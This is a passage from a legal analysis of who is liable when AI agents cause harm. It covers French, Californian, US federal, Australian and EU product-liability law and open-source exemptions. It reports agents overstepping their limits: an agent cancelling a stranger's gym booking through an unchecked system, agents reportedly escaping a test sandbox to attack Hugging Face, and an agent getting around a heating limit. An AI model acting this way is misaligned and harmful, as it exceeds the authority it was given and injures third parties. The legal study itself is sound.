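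French law has a much broader rule, in Article 1242 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. The courts apply it to almost any physical object. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, settled that definition in *Franck* (1941), when it held that a thief who had run someone over in a stolen car was the car's keeper instead of the owner. A keeper can't escape liability by proving reasonable care, and needs to show something like an external event that they could neither foresee nor resist.

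French courts sometimes divide this responsibility. In a 1956 case about an exploding oxygen cylinder, the Court of Cassation accepted that the person holding an object may control its behaviour (how people handle and use it) while the manufacturer still controls its structure (its internal make-up). Whoever controls the structure is liable if a hidden flaw makes the cylinder burst, and whoever controls the behaviour is liable if someone drops it on a colleague's foot.

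It is hard to treat the user as the keeper of an AI agent's behaviour and the suppliers of the model and framework as the keepers of its structure, because the behaviour comes out of the structure. When an agent switches off the heating, that action results from the model's training together with the user's settings and instructions, and it may be impossible to tell which of them mattered most. The provider also keeps control of an online model, while a user can alter a downloaded one. The distinction between the two kinds of keeper has lost much of its use against manufacturers, since the Court of Cassation held in 2018 that a claim against the keeper of a defective structure belongs under the separate rules on defective products.

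It is also uncertain whether software counts as a "thing" under this rule. The French justice ministry's 2017 draft reform of civil liability would have restricted the rule to physical objects. In the heating case, a French guest could avoid the problem by relying on the burst pipe, which is undoubtedly a thing and is normally in the householder's keeping. The careful user would then probably have to pay, and the court would not need to decide anything about AI.

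### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses one part of the question. In civil claims, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording is wide enough to cover a model provider, a framework's maintainers, a user who rewrote some of the code and a user who only installed it.

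The statute does not make any of them liable, and the claimant must still prove every element of a claim, such as negligence or a defective product. The statute also expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets defendants point to the fault of others. The user in the heating case could not tell a Californian court, "The agent decided this by itself, so I didn't cause it," but could argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to get around a minimum temperature, or that a badly written skill was to blame.

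These arguments can come close to the forbidden autonomy defense. A lawyer who may not plead autonomy can still call an expert to explain how unpredictable the model is, and judges will have to decide when such evidence is really about foreseeability. The law's main effect is probably to stop defendants from all blaming a program that nobody can sue. It gives the guest no claim against a user who took reasonable care.

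### Intent and unrequested break-ins

Hacking laws were written for people who mean to break in. The central offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which Amazon sued Perplexity, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A user who has an agent break into a rival's email has committed that offence, using the agent as a tool. But if the user asks for a cheap flight and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system to find one, the user did not intend the break-in, and a court could not convict the agent because it is not a person.

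Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted by Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

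The hearing followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face cut off their access after four and a half days and more than 17,600 automated attacks, according to Rutherford's *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (2026).

Ballard Spahr points to a CFAA provision on recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The firm adds that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. A prosecutor would have the best case against someone who switched off a capable model's safeguards and set it to find vulnerabilities, and a much weaker one against an ordinary user looking for a flight.

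The gap also affects compensation, because a victim who sues under the CFAA must prove the same intentional access. But Weil's warning is too broad if read to cover all civil claims, because a careless user can be liable in negligence without intent. Ohm told the senators that state tort law could hold AI companies to account. He also wanted Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack, and to impose strict liability where an attack leads to death or serious injury (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

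### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October, the day after the hearing, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA so that both operators and developers could face criminal and civil liability when an agent hacks. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a separate test for each:

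| | Who it would cover | When they would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whoever runs the agent, which would normally include the user | They knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking |
| Developer | Whoever builds the agent | They knew or should have known that it could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place |

Roll Call reported that Hawley summarized the bill as making users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design, which differs slightly from the bill's tests. A recklessness test would cover more users than a knowledge test, because people can be reckless by ignoring an obvious risk without knowing that harm will follow. The developer's test in the table is closer to ordinary negligence than to recklessness. Under either version, a careful user would not be liable, and developers would carry the heavier burden.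 A framework's maintainers could reply that the ability to hack comes from another company's model, and it is unclear how the bill would treat them.

Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had formally introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. No report of a vote had appeared by early December 2026, and the bill is not law.

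### The user's permission and the website's

A user's permission does not necessarily entitle an agent to do whatever the user could do on a website, though users often assume it does. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had given Power, a company that collected people's messages from several social networks, access to their accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges compared this to borrowing a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arriving at the bank with a shotgun; the bank may refuse entry despite the friend's permission.

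The district judge in *Amazon v. Perplexity* extended this principle to AI agents in March 2026, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction in August without rejecting the principle. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, whereas Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the user's computer, which then communicated with Amazon. ZwillGen points out that because the court found that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, it did not decide whether the access was authorised.

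Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the shopping assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel had sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims.

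If the user is the one who gains access, the user is the obvious person for a website to sue. The judges were uneasy about this, and they read the statute narrowly partly because people who simply use an AI browser could become criminals under Amazon's theory. But a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's ability to control its customers' access through terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), and asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users. Contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but later accepted a $500,000 judgment for breaking LinkedIn's user agreement.

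OpenClaw users are at least as exposed to liability as Perplexity's users. Their agents usually contact websites from the user's own machine, and no company backs the framework as Perplexity backs its browser. A user who has clicked "I agree" on a site that bans automated access may breach that contract as soon as the agent logs in, however carefully the agent behaves.

### Liability without fault for whoever runs the model

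The simplest way to close these gaps would be to make whoever runs an AI model liable for what it does, however careful they were. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the attack on Hugging Face, proposes treating whoever deploys a model as if they had done what the model did. Where an offence requires intent, a court would look for intent in the AI. The proposal covers both criminal and civil liability, and it includes private individuals who run a downloaded model.

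The main argument for it is about incentives. Take the invented figures used earlier, a 1 in 500 chance each winter of a €50,000 accident, and suppose a minimum temperature cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000. The expected loss falls from €100 to €10. Under negligence law, a user who has set the minimum has taken enough care, so the guests bear the remaining €10. Under strict liability, the user bears it and has a reason to consider whether the agent is worth using at all. The economist Steven Shavell set out this general advantage of strict liability in 1980. A commenter on the post adds that negligence can discourage companies from investigating risks, because a record of known dangers may later be used to prove they were careless.

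Critics in the same discussion mostly attack the rule's criminal liability. One accepts that the owner of a dog that bites should pay the medical bills, but finds it "deranged" to treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim. Another points out that a company convicted under the rule would pay a fine while an individual could go to prison, so any sensible person would set up a shell company before running a model. The author concedes that the law should be more lenient with individuals. These objections seem decisive against punishing a careful user, because a criminal conviction expresses blame and a careful user is not to blame.

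Civil liability without fault is easier to defend, but it has problems too. Many private users could not pay damages for a broken hip, let alone a serious data breach, so the rule would need compulsory insurance like drivers' insurance. The post's premise is that liability should fall on the party best able to prevent harm. When the flaw is in the model, the user is seldom that party, which is one reason some legislators would rather impose strict liability on the model's developer.

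The proposal also leaves unclear who runs a user-configured agent. Its examples assign liability to whoever operates the model, so a company whose online model drives an OpenClaw agent would be liable, and the user would be liable only when running a downloaded model. But the user chose the framework, the permissions and the task in both situations. The AI Incident Database lists the user in the gym case as the deployer, and Anthropic and Steinberger among the developers. A legislature would have to choose between these approaches or make both the user and the company liable.

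In 2020, the European Parliament proposed a more limited version, under which operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury. Other operators would have been liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The Commission did not adopt the strict part, and in 2025 it withdrew its own fault-based proposal. In general, then, neither EU nor American law makes a careful user liable merely for running an agent.

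### The gym case

Andrew had authorized his agent to manage his own bookings. He had no power to cancel a stranger's booking, so he could not have given the agent that power. The agent had no apparent authority either, because the booking system accepted the cancellation only for lack of any check, and nobody at the gym had relied on Andrew's word.

Vicarious liability fails because there is no wrongdoer. Even if a human assistant had struck the stranger off the waiting list, it would be hard to name a tort that entitled the stranger to damages. A French lawyer might argue that Andrew was the keeper of the agent and that the lost place was a lost chance, which French courts sometimes compensate, but would first have to persuade the court that software counts as a thing in law. If the gym had been in California, AB 316 would stop Andrew from pleading that the agent acted by itself, but he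 could still argue that he had no reason to expect the removal.

Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, called the incident Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. A prosecutor would struggle to show that Andrew committed a crime. Section 478.1 of the Australian Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, but the person must intend the access or modification and know that it is unauthorised. If the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked about the waiting list, he did not intend the removal. If it acted afterwards, he had asked whether it could move him up, which still falls short of intending to cancel someone else's place. A defence lawyer could also dispute that the data was restricted, because the agent reported, in the message quoted by Schneier on Security, that the system made no authorisation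 checks on cancelling other people's reservations.

American law would probably leave the same gap. Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Andrew would have accessed the gym's system if the requests came from his computer, while the company behind the model only sent instructions to that computer, as Perplexity had done. But Andrew did not intend to access the stranger's booking. The Hawley-Murphy bill might change the result if its final version adopts a recklessness test, because the agent had told him about one flaw before he asked for a better place in the queue. A knowledge test would probably not cover him.

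The gym has a more promising claim, for breach of contract. If its membership terms prohibit automated bookings or tampering with other members' places, it could argue that Andrew broke them through the software he used. A breach of contract does not normally depend on intent. The gym could suspend his membership or claim the cost of putting things right. The stranger is not a party to that contract and would normally have no claim under it.

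## When an open-source maintainer is liable

If the user took reasonable care, the guest with the broken hip has to seek compensation from the people who supplied the software, starting with the framework's maintainers. In the EU, their strict liability depends mainly on whether they supplied the framework as part of a commercial activity, and OpenClaw's maintainers probably did not. They could still be liable for carelessness, although courts have said very little about what the author of a free program owes to strangers.

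### Software as a product

The Product Liability Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product causes injury, property damage or the destruction of private data. Its 1985 predecessor defined a product as a movable item, and lawyers disputed whether that included software supplied without a disc or device. Article 4 of the new directive explicitly includes software. Recital 13, an explanatory paragraph that helps judges interpret the articles, adds that software is covered whether it is stored on a device or accessed online. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer.

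The same recital classes "the mere source code of software" as information, which is not a product. Open-source maintainers might try to rely on this because they publish source code. A court would probably reject the argument when people download the code to run it. If publishing source code were always outside the rules, the directive would hardly need a separate exclusion for open-source software.

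That exclusion, in Article 2(2), covers open-source programs that people write or distribute "outside the course of a commercial activity". Recital 14 describes such software as openly shared code that anyone may freely use, change and pass on. The MIT licence, which OpenClaw uses, fits that description. A licence that forbids business use does not, even if the code is public. A comparison by Interoperable Europe shows that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act is worded differently, so a project can be covered by one law but not the other.

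### What counts as a commercial activity

The directive does not define "commercial activity". Free supply can still be commercial, because Article 4 covers supply "in return for payment or free of charge". A lack of profit does not settle the matter either. The 1985 directive also had a defence for products made outside business, but the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it in *Veedfald* (2001), where a Danish public hospital had ruined a donated kidney with a defective fluid made by another public hospital. Taxpayers had funded the treatment and the patient had paid nothing.

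The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of digital products, uses the same concept and explains it in more detail. A court deciding a compensation claim could use those explanations but would not have to. In 2026 the Commission published guidance on the regulation. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the signs of commercial activity include selling the software, offering a paid business edition and making money from other services through it.

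Reading the two laws together gives these likely results:

| Project | Commercial? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby project in a public repository | No | Recital 14 of the directive excludes contributing code and, normally, sharing it in open repositories |
| Donations | No, unless the author is seeking a profit | The Cyber Resilience Act treats donations above cost as a possible sign of commerce, but accepts them where there is no profit motive |
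| Corporate sponsorship | Not by itself | Under the same regulation, the source of the funding does not decide the matter |
| Paid support | Probably, if the maintainer charges more than its costs | The regulation lists this as a sign of commerce |
| Paid hosted version | Yes for the hosted version, uncertain for the free download | The directive covers software supplied as an online service |
| Personal data in exchange for the software | Yes, with a narrow exception | Recital 14 treats the data like a price |
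| Foundation funded by an AI company | Probably not | Recital 14 normally excludes non-profit organisations |

The Cyber Resilience Act disregards how a product's development "has been financed" (recital 18, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 18*), but recital 26 of the directive gives products supplied in a "sponsoring campaign" as an example of commercial supply. These are consistent because giving money to someone else's project is different from supplying a free product to promote one's own business. A drinks company that hands out free bicycle lights at a race is promoting its business. Similarly, an AI company that publishes its own free framework to sell more use of its model is probably acting commercially.

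Liability is harder to determine when a free program is also offered as a paid hosted service. Suppose a maintainer gives a program away and also charges €10 a month to run it for people. Someone injured by a free copy could argue that the download advertises the paid service and is therefore part of the business. The maintainer would answer that it supplied that copy to the public for free. The injured person's argument seems stronger when one company controls both versions, and weaker when an unrelated company sells the hosting.

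The exception for personal data covers only data used exclusively to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. It would cover crash reports used to fix a security hole, but not if the maintainer also used them to target advertisements and required users to provide them to get the program.

Because Article 2(2) uses the word "or", a literal reading excludes software that a company's employees develop as part of their jobs, as long as a charity supplies it. A claimant would object that companies could then avoid liability by having a friendly foundation supply their products. No court has yet had to decide whether the literal reading is correct.

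### OpenClaw and its sponsors

The exclusion probably covers OpenClaw, because a non-profit foundation supplies the program free under an open-source licence. Money from OpenAI and Red Hat and full-time maintainers from Tencent would not change that if courts follow the Cyber Resilience Act. The guest could then not hold the foundation strictly liable under the directive. The volunteer who wrote the heating skill would normally fall outside the directive too.

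The guest's best reply would concern OpenAI, which funds the project, sells access to models that can run the agents, and employs the founder, who still makes the technical decisions. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's use of software as a platform to make money from other services is a sign of commercial activity. But the foundation, which supplies OpenClaw, does not sell a model, so the guest would have to show that OpenAI is itself a manufacturer, perhaps because it "has a product designed", one of the ways to qualify under Article 4. That is difficult when users can just as easily connect a model from Anthropic.

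The guest would have a considerably stronger case if a contract gave OpenAI control over releases, or if OpenAI paid the foundation to make its model the default. The same would be true if the foundation itself ran a paid hosted version. The answer may therefore change over time, so a court would need to look at how the foundation operated when it supplied the version that caused the accident.

### Free code inside a company's product

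Under Recital 15, a business that builds free software into something it supplies commercially is liable for that software's defects. The unpaid author is not, because the author never placed anything on the market. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), puts the author's exclusion into the text of the law itself, in section 4.

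Suppose a company sells a €200 thermostat with OpenClaw inside, and a fault in OpenClaw turns off the heating. The guest can claim from the thermostat company without proving that anyone was careless. The company cannot use the directive to recover the money from OpenClaw's volunteers, because Article 14 gives recourse only against others who are liable under the directive. If the faulty part came from a small software firm that charges for its work, the guest could claim from that firm as well. Article 12 lets the thermostat company agree not to seek recourse from such a firm, but the agreement does not affect the guest's claim.

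A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer even if someone else built it, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to businesses that sell agents under their own brand. These businesses are strictly liable for injuries but not for a customer's lost money. A free package can also count as commercial. NVIDIA, for example, could find it hard to describe its OpenClaw installation package as non-commercial, because it sells chips.

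A business that sells no software may still be a manufacturer. Article 4 includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the directive also covers products first put into service in the course of a commercial activity. A hotel that assembles an agent from OpenClaw and several skills to run its heating could arguably fit both descriptions, and an injured guest could then hold it strictly liable for a defect. A private person who assembles the same agent at home is not acting commercially, so this argument does not apply in the heating case.

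Suing the maker of an ordinary thermostat that the user later connected to OpenClaw doesn't help either, because under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. Recital 15 rests on the assumption that a business brings the free code to the public, but a user-configured agent may involve no such business.

### Which releases the new rules cover

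The 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. The new directive as first published applied to products placed on the market *after* 9 December, which left out that day. A correction changed the wording to "after December 8, 2026", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

These dates are easier to apply to physical goods than to software. A manufacturer places each kettle on the market separately, so one sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if the design dates from 2020. It is unclear whether each download of an old program also counts as a new product, or whether the program entered the market once, when it was released.

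Recital 40 also treats a product as made available again when an update modifies it substantially. Where product-safety rules set no test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger. If a company's agent could only draft emails when it went on sale in October 2026, and an update in February 2027 lets it make payments, the updated agent probably falls under the new rules, whereas an update that only corrected a spelling mistake in a menu would not bring it under them. A claimant might also argue that a faulty update is itself a product, because it is software.

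A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw needs to record which version it supplied and when, because new versions appear so often. The real incidents described earlier all happened too early for the new directive to apply.

The directive also needs national laws to give it effect. Reed Smith recorded the following position in August 2026:

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
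| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law in October, that it applies from 9 December, and that it keeps the open-source exception. Other states may have acted during the autumn. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline, although it is outside the EU.

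Since *Marshall* (1986), the Court of Justice has held that nobody can rely on a directive directly against a private party. If Spain misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a guest injured in Madrid could not use the new rules to sue a software company. Spanish judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the guest might claim compensation from the state for the delay.

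### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The OpenClaw foundation is probably an "open-source software steward" under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and keeps them viable (definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*). An individual cannot be a steward. OpenClaw is free, but companies use it and build on it, so a regulator could well regard it as intended for commercial activities.

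Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. They must:

- adopt and document a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities that supervise product safety;
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that the steward is involved in the development;
- report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for developing the software.

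Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives them 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

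Under the regulation's wording, stewards' duties appear to begin on 11 December 2027, along with most of the other rules. The article on reporting already applies, but the article that extends it to stewards is not among the provisions with an early start. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaching these duties.

These are duties to regulators, so the guest could not collect damages merely because a security policy was missing. The list could still influence a negligence claim. From the end of 2027, a foundation with no process for handling reported vulnerabilities will find it hard to argue that it didn't need one.

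### Careless maintainers

The open-source exclusion only removes a project from the directive. Article 2(4) preserves national claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, including ordinary negligence. A maintainer who knowingly publishes a release that ignores every temperature limit is not immune just because the program was free. The guest would have to prove that the maintainer owed a duty of care and breached it.

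The English case *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* came closest to deciding whether open-source developers owe such a duty. Tulip, a company connected to Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented Bitcoin, said that hackers had destroyed its codes for bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It sued the developers of several Bitcoin networks to make them write a software change that would restore its access. Tulip argued that the developers owed it both a duty of care and a fiduciary duty, which is the duty of loyalty a trustee owes to the people whose money it manages.

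In 2022 Mrs Justice Falk held that neither claim had a realistic chance. Tulip had suffered purely economic loss, and its complaint was that the developers had failed to rescue it from someone else's wrong, which English law seldom requires. But she thought it conceivable that developers who change software take on some responsibility not to harm users, for instance by introducing a malicious bug. The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in 2023 and allowed the case to go to trial. Lord Justice Birss thought it arguable that people who control a network's code have power over other people's property and owe duties as a result. The developers argued that they were a shifting group of volunteers without that kind of control.

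The case never went to trial. Tulip dropped its claim after the High Court found, in a separate case in 2024, that Wright had not invented Bitcoin and had forged documents. The appeal ruling therefore establishes only that the duty was arguable. It does not bind courts in the EU, though judges in Ireland, another common-law country, could take it into account.

The guest's claim is stronger than Tulip's in two ways. A broken hip is a physical injury, so the reluctance to compensate pure economic loss does not apply. And a maintainer who publishes a dangerous release has acted, whereas Tulip complained of a failure to act. The guest's claim is weaker on control. The Bitcoin developers could allegedly change a network that everyone shared, but OpenClaw's maintainers cannot stop a user from running an old version or rewriting the code, so it would be difficult to treat them as trustees of a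 user's heating system.

A court would then have to decide what a reasonable maintainer does. It could not reasonably expect a student who shares a weekend project to test it in every kind of house. It can expect a foundation with ten paid staff to act on credible reports of serious faults and to protect its release process from intruders. The foundation may also be vicariously liable for its employees because they, unlike the agent, can commit a legal wrong.

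In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 is another obstacle for claimants. Subject to exceptions, it shields a non-profit's volunteers from personal liability for ordinary negligence in their volunteer work, but it doesn't protect the organisation or its paid employees. It is uncertain how the Act would apply to maintainers paid by Tencent or OpenAI, since the foundation doesn't pay them but they are hardly volunteers in the usual sense.

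### Software as a product in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the directive's definition. State courts develop most product liability law, often with help from the American Law Institute. Its 1998 *Restatement* on product liability defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially, and includes other things when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a mushroom guide were not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to do its job might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a formula for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

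In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida applied these ideas to generative AI. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, took his own life. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

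Courts have handled product liability claims against social media platforms differently. In addiction cases, a Californian state judge declined in 2023 to treat whole platforms as products but allowed negligence claims. A month later, a federal judge in the same state examined the platforms feature by feature. In July 2025 a New York appeal court dismissed product claims over social media's alleged role in a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, mainly because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what others post. No American appeal court appears to have decided whether an AI agent is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would define AI systems as products.

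The reasoning in *Garcia* would fit the heating case, since the guest complains about what the program did to a boiler, not about any idea it expressed. But the maintainers could argue that they are not "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing" products, as the *Restatement* requires for strict liability. That test covers a company that hands out free samples but not a hobbyist who publishes code. A foundation that distributes software every day is somewhere in between, and non-profit status alone may not protect it. American claimants would therefore have to argue about much the same facts as European ones, with less legislation to guide the judge.

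### Whether the exemption is justified

The first economic argument for exempting maintainers is that those who charge nothing can't raise a price to cover liability. In the invented example used earlier, the remaining expected loss is €10 per user each winter. A company with 100,000 customers can add €10 to its price and use the €1 million to insure itself. A volunteer who gives the program away has no such income, and could owe more as more people use it.

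Supporters of an exemption also fear that liability would make volunteers stop publishing. When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, critics worried that a broad reading of "commercial" would attach legal duties and possible fines to every act of sharing code, according to OpenForum Europe (2023), which welcomed the later compromise. heise online's *Update for liability law* says the German exception is similarly meant to spare the community "incalculable liability risks". Nobody knows how many developers would stop, because nobody has tried going without an exemption. The worry is still plausible, since someone who earns nothing from a project loses little income by abandoning it.

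One argument against the exemption is that an injured person needs the same medical care whether or not the software was free. In a related debate about AI liability in general, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament on the claim that such rules hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The exemption can also distort competition. A start-up that sells an agent must pay for its defects, while a foundation supported by much larger companies can give away a competing agent with the same defect and face only negligence claims.

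The case for the exemption is weakest for software that users assemble themselves. If a company builds open-source code into a thermostat, the exemption costs the victim little because the company still has to pay. But when a user installs the code at home, the exemption may remove the only defendant connected with the framework who would be strictly liable.

Abolishing the exemption would not necessarily help victims, though. A small foundation could not pay for many serious accidents, and its individual contributors could pay for even fewer. It would be better to keep volunteers exempt and compensate victims from another source. Article 8(5) of the directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to claim from, preferably without using public revenue. A state could fund such a scheme for open-source agents through a levy on the companies that earn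 money when people run these agents.

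## Defects, default settings and changes made by the user

Suppose a company sells the framework in the heating case for €10 a month, so the open-source exclusion does not protect it. The guest must then prove that the framework was defective and that the defect caused the fall. The company will reply that its software worked as designed and that the user created the danger by picking the model, adding the skill and letting the agent change the heating without asking.

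### The European test

Under Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent is therefore not defective merely because it writes dull emails. Under recital 30, courts should assess expected safety by what the public at large may expect and disregard what a particular person expected. The guest can therefore rely on the test without having seen the software.

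Courts must weigh all the circumstances. Article 7 names nine, including recalls and a special rule for products meant to prevent damage. The other seven apply to most agents:

| Circumstance | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| Presentation and instructions | Advertising an agent as safe to leave alone overnight raises what people may expect |
| Foreseeable use | The maker must allow for predictable misuse |
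| Learning after release | New behaviour counts, even if nobody programmed it |
| Other products | The maker must consider the boilers, models and skills that people are likely to connect |
| Time | The maker's responsibility lasts as long as its control |
| Safety requirements | Cybersecurity rules help set the standard |
| Intended users | A tool for programmers may assume more knowledge than one for households |

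Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses, which also fits a user who inattentively taps "allow" on the sixtieth prompt of the day. Foreseeable use also covers "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" (recital 46). For example, OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per installation, but a maker could easily predict that a whole family will share one agent.

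The company cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the agent to turn off the heating. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The guest must still show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so unexpected behaviour is not always a defect.

Courts normally judge a product, such as a kettle, as it was when the manufacturer put it on the market. But a software maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so it can also be liable for dangers that arise later. Suppose a thermostat maker switches its readings to Fahrenheit in November. The agent still assumes Celsius, so it mistakes 40 degrees, which is close to freezing, for a heatwave and turns the heating off. If the framework company could have fixed this with an update but didn't,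 it can't defend itself by proving that the software worked when it was sold. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to publish updates, but it can make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by the lack of one.

If the company publishes a fix and the user ignores it, recital 51 lets the company argue that installing the fix was beyond its control. That argument works only for dangers that arose after the sale. If the fault was there from the start, the user's failure to update is a third party's omission, which under Article 13 does not reduce the guest's claim.

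### The American tests

Most American courts distinguish between defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Every copy of a program is normally identical, so arguments about agents will mostly concern design and warnings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that American law has not settled the boundary between products and services, and that agents straddle it. Some claims may therefore never reach the question of defects.

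The dominant test for design defects weighs risk against utility. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) traces this test to Learned Hand's formula. For AI, it treats the formula's burden as the cost of building safeguards such as content filters, human oversight or a ban on creating certain sub-agents.

In the invented example used earlier, a minimum temperature cuts the expected loss from €100 to €10 per user each winter. If 100,000 customers use the framework for heating, building in the limit saves €9 million a winter, so leaving it out to save €200,000 in development costs would be hard to defend. If only 1,000 customers use it for heating, the limit saves €90,000 a winter, and leaving it out would be much easier to defend. The maker of a general-purpose framework can't build a limit for every device its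 customers might connect. The guest would do better to propose a safeguard that helps with many devices, such as asking users to set firm limits whenever they connect something that can cause physical harm.

Some states also allow a claim if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California accepted either test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its supreme court limited the consumer test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience. Few people know how a language model plans its actions, though most would expect a heating controller not to let an occupied house freeze. The European test depends on what people are *entitled* to expect, so even if the public came to assume that agents often delete files, a European court could still hold that people are entitled to expect better.

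A product can also be defective because the maker failed to give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks. A warning rarely excuses a design that the maker could easily have made safer, and recital 31 contains the same principle for Europe.

### Whether a dangerous default is a defect

A user who keeps the default settings has changed nothing, so any danger in them comes from the maker. A hypothetical example is a company selling OpenClaw, which leaves approval prompts and sandboxing off by default. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page called the mode without prompts "YOLO", short for "you only live once". According to the later version, OpenClaw by default refuses to let a sandboxed agent run commands on the user's computer, but that helps only users who have turned sandboxing on.

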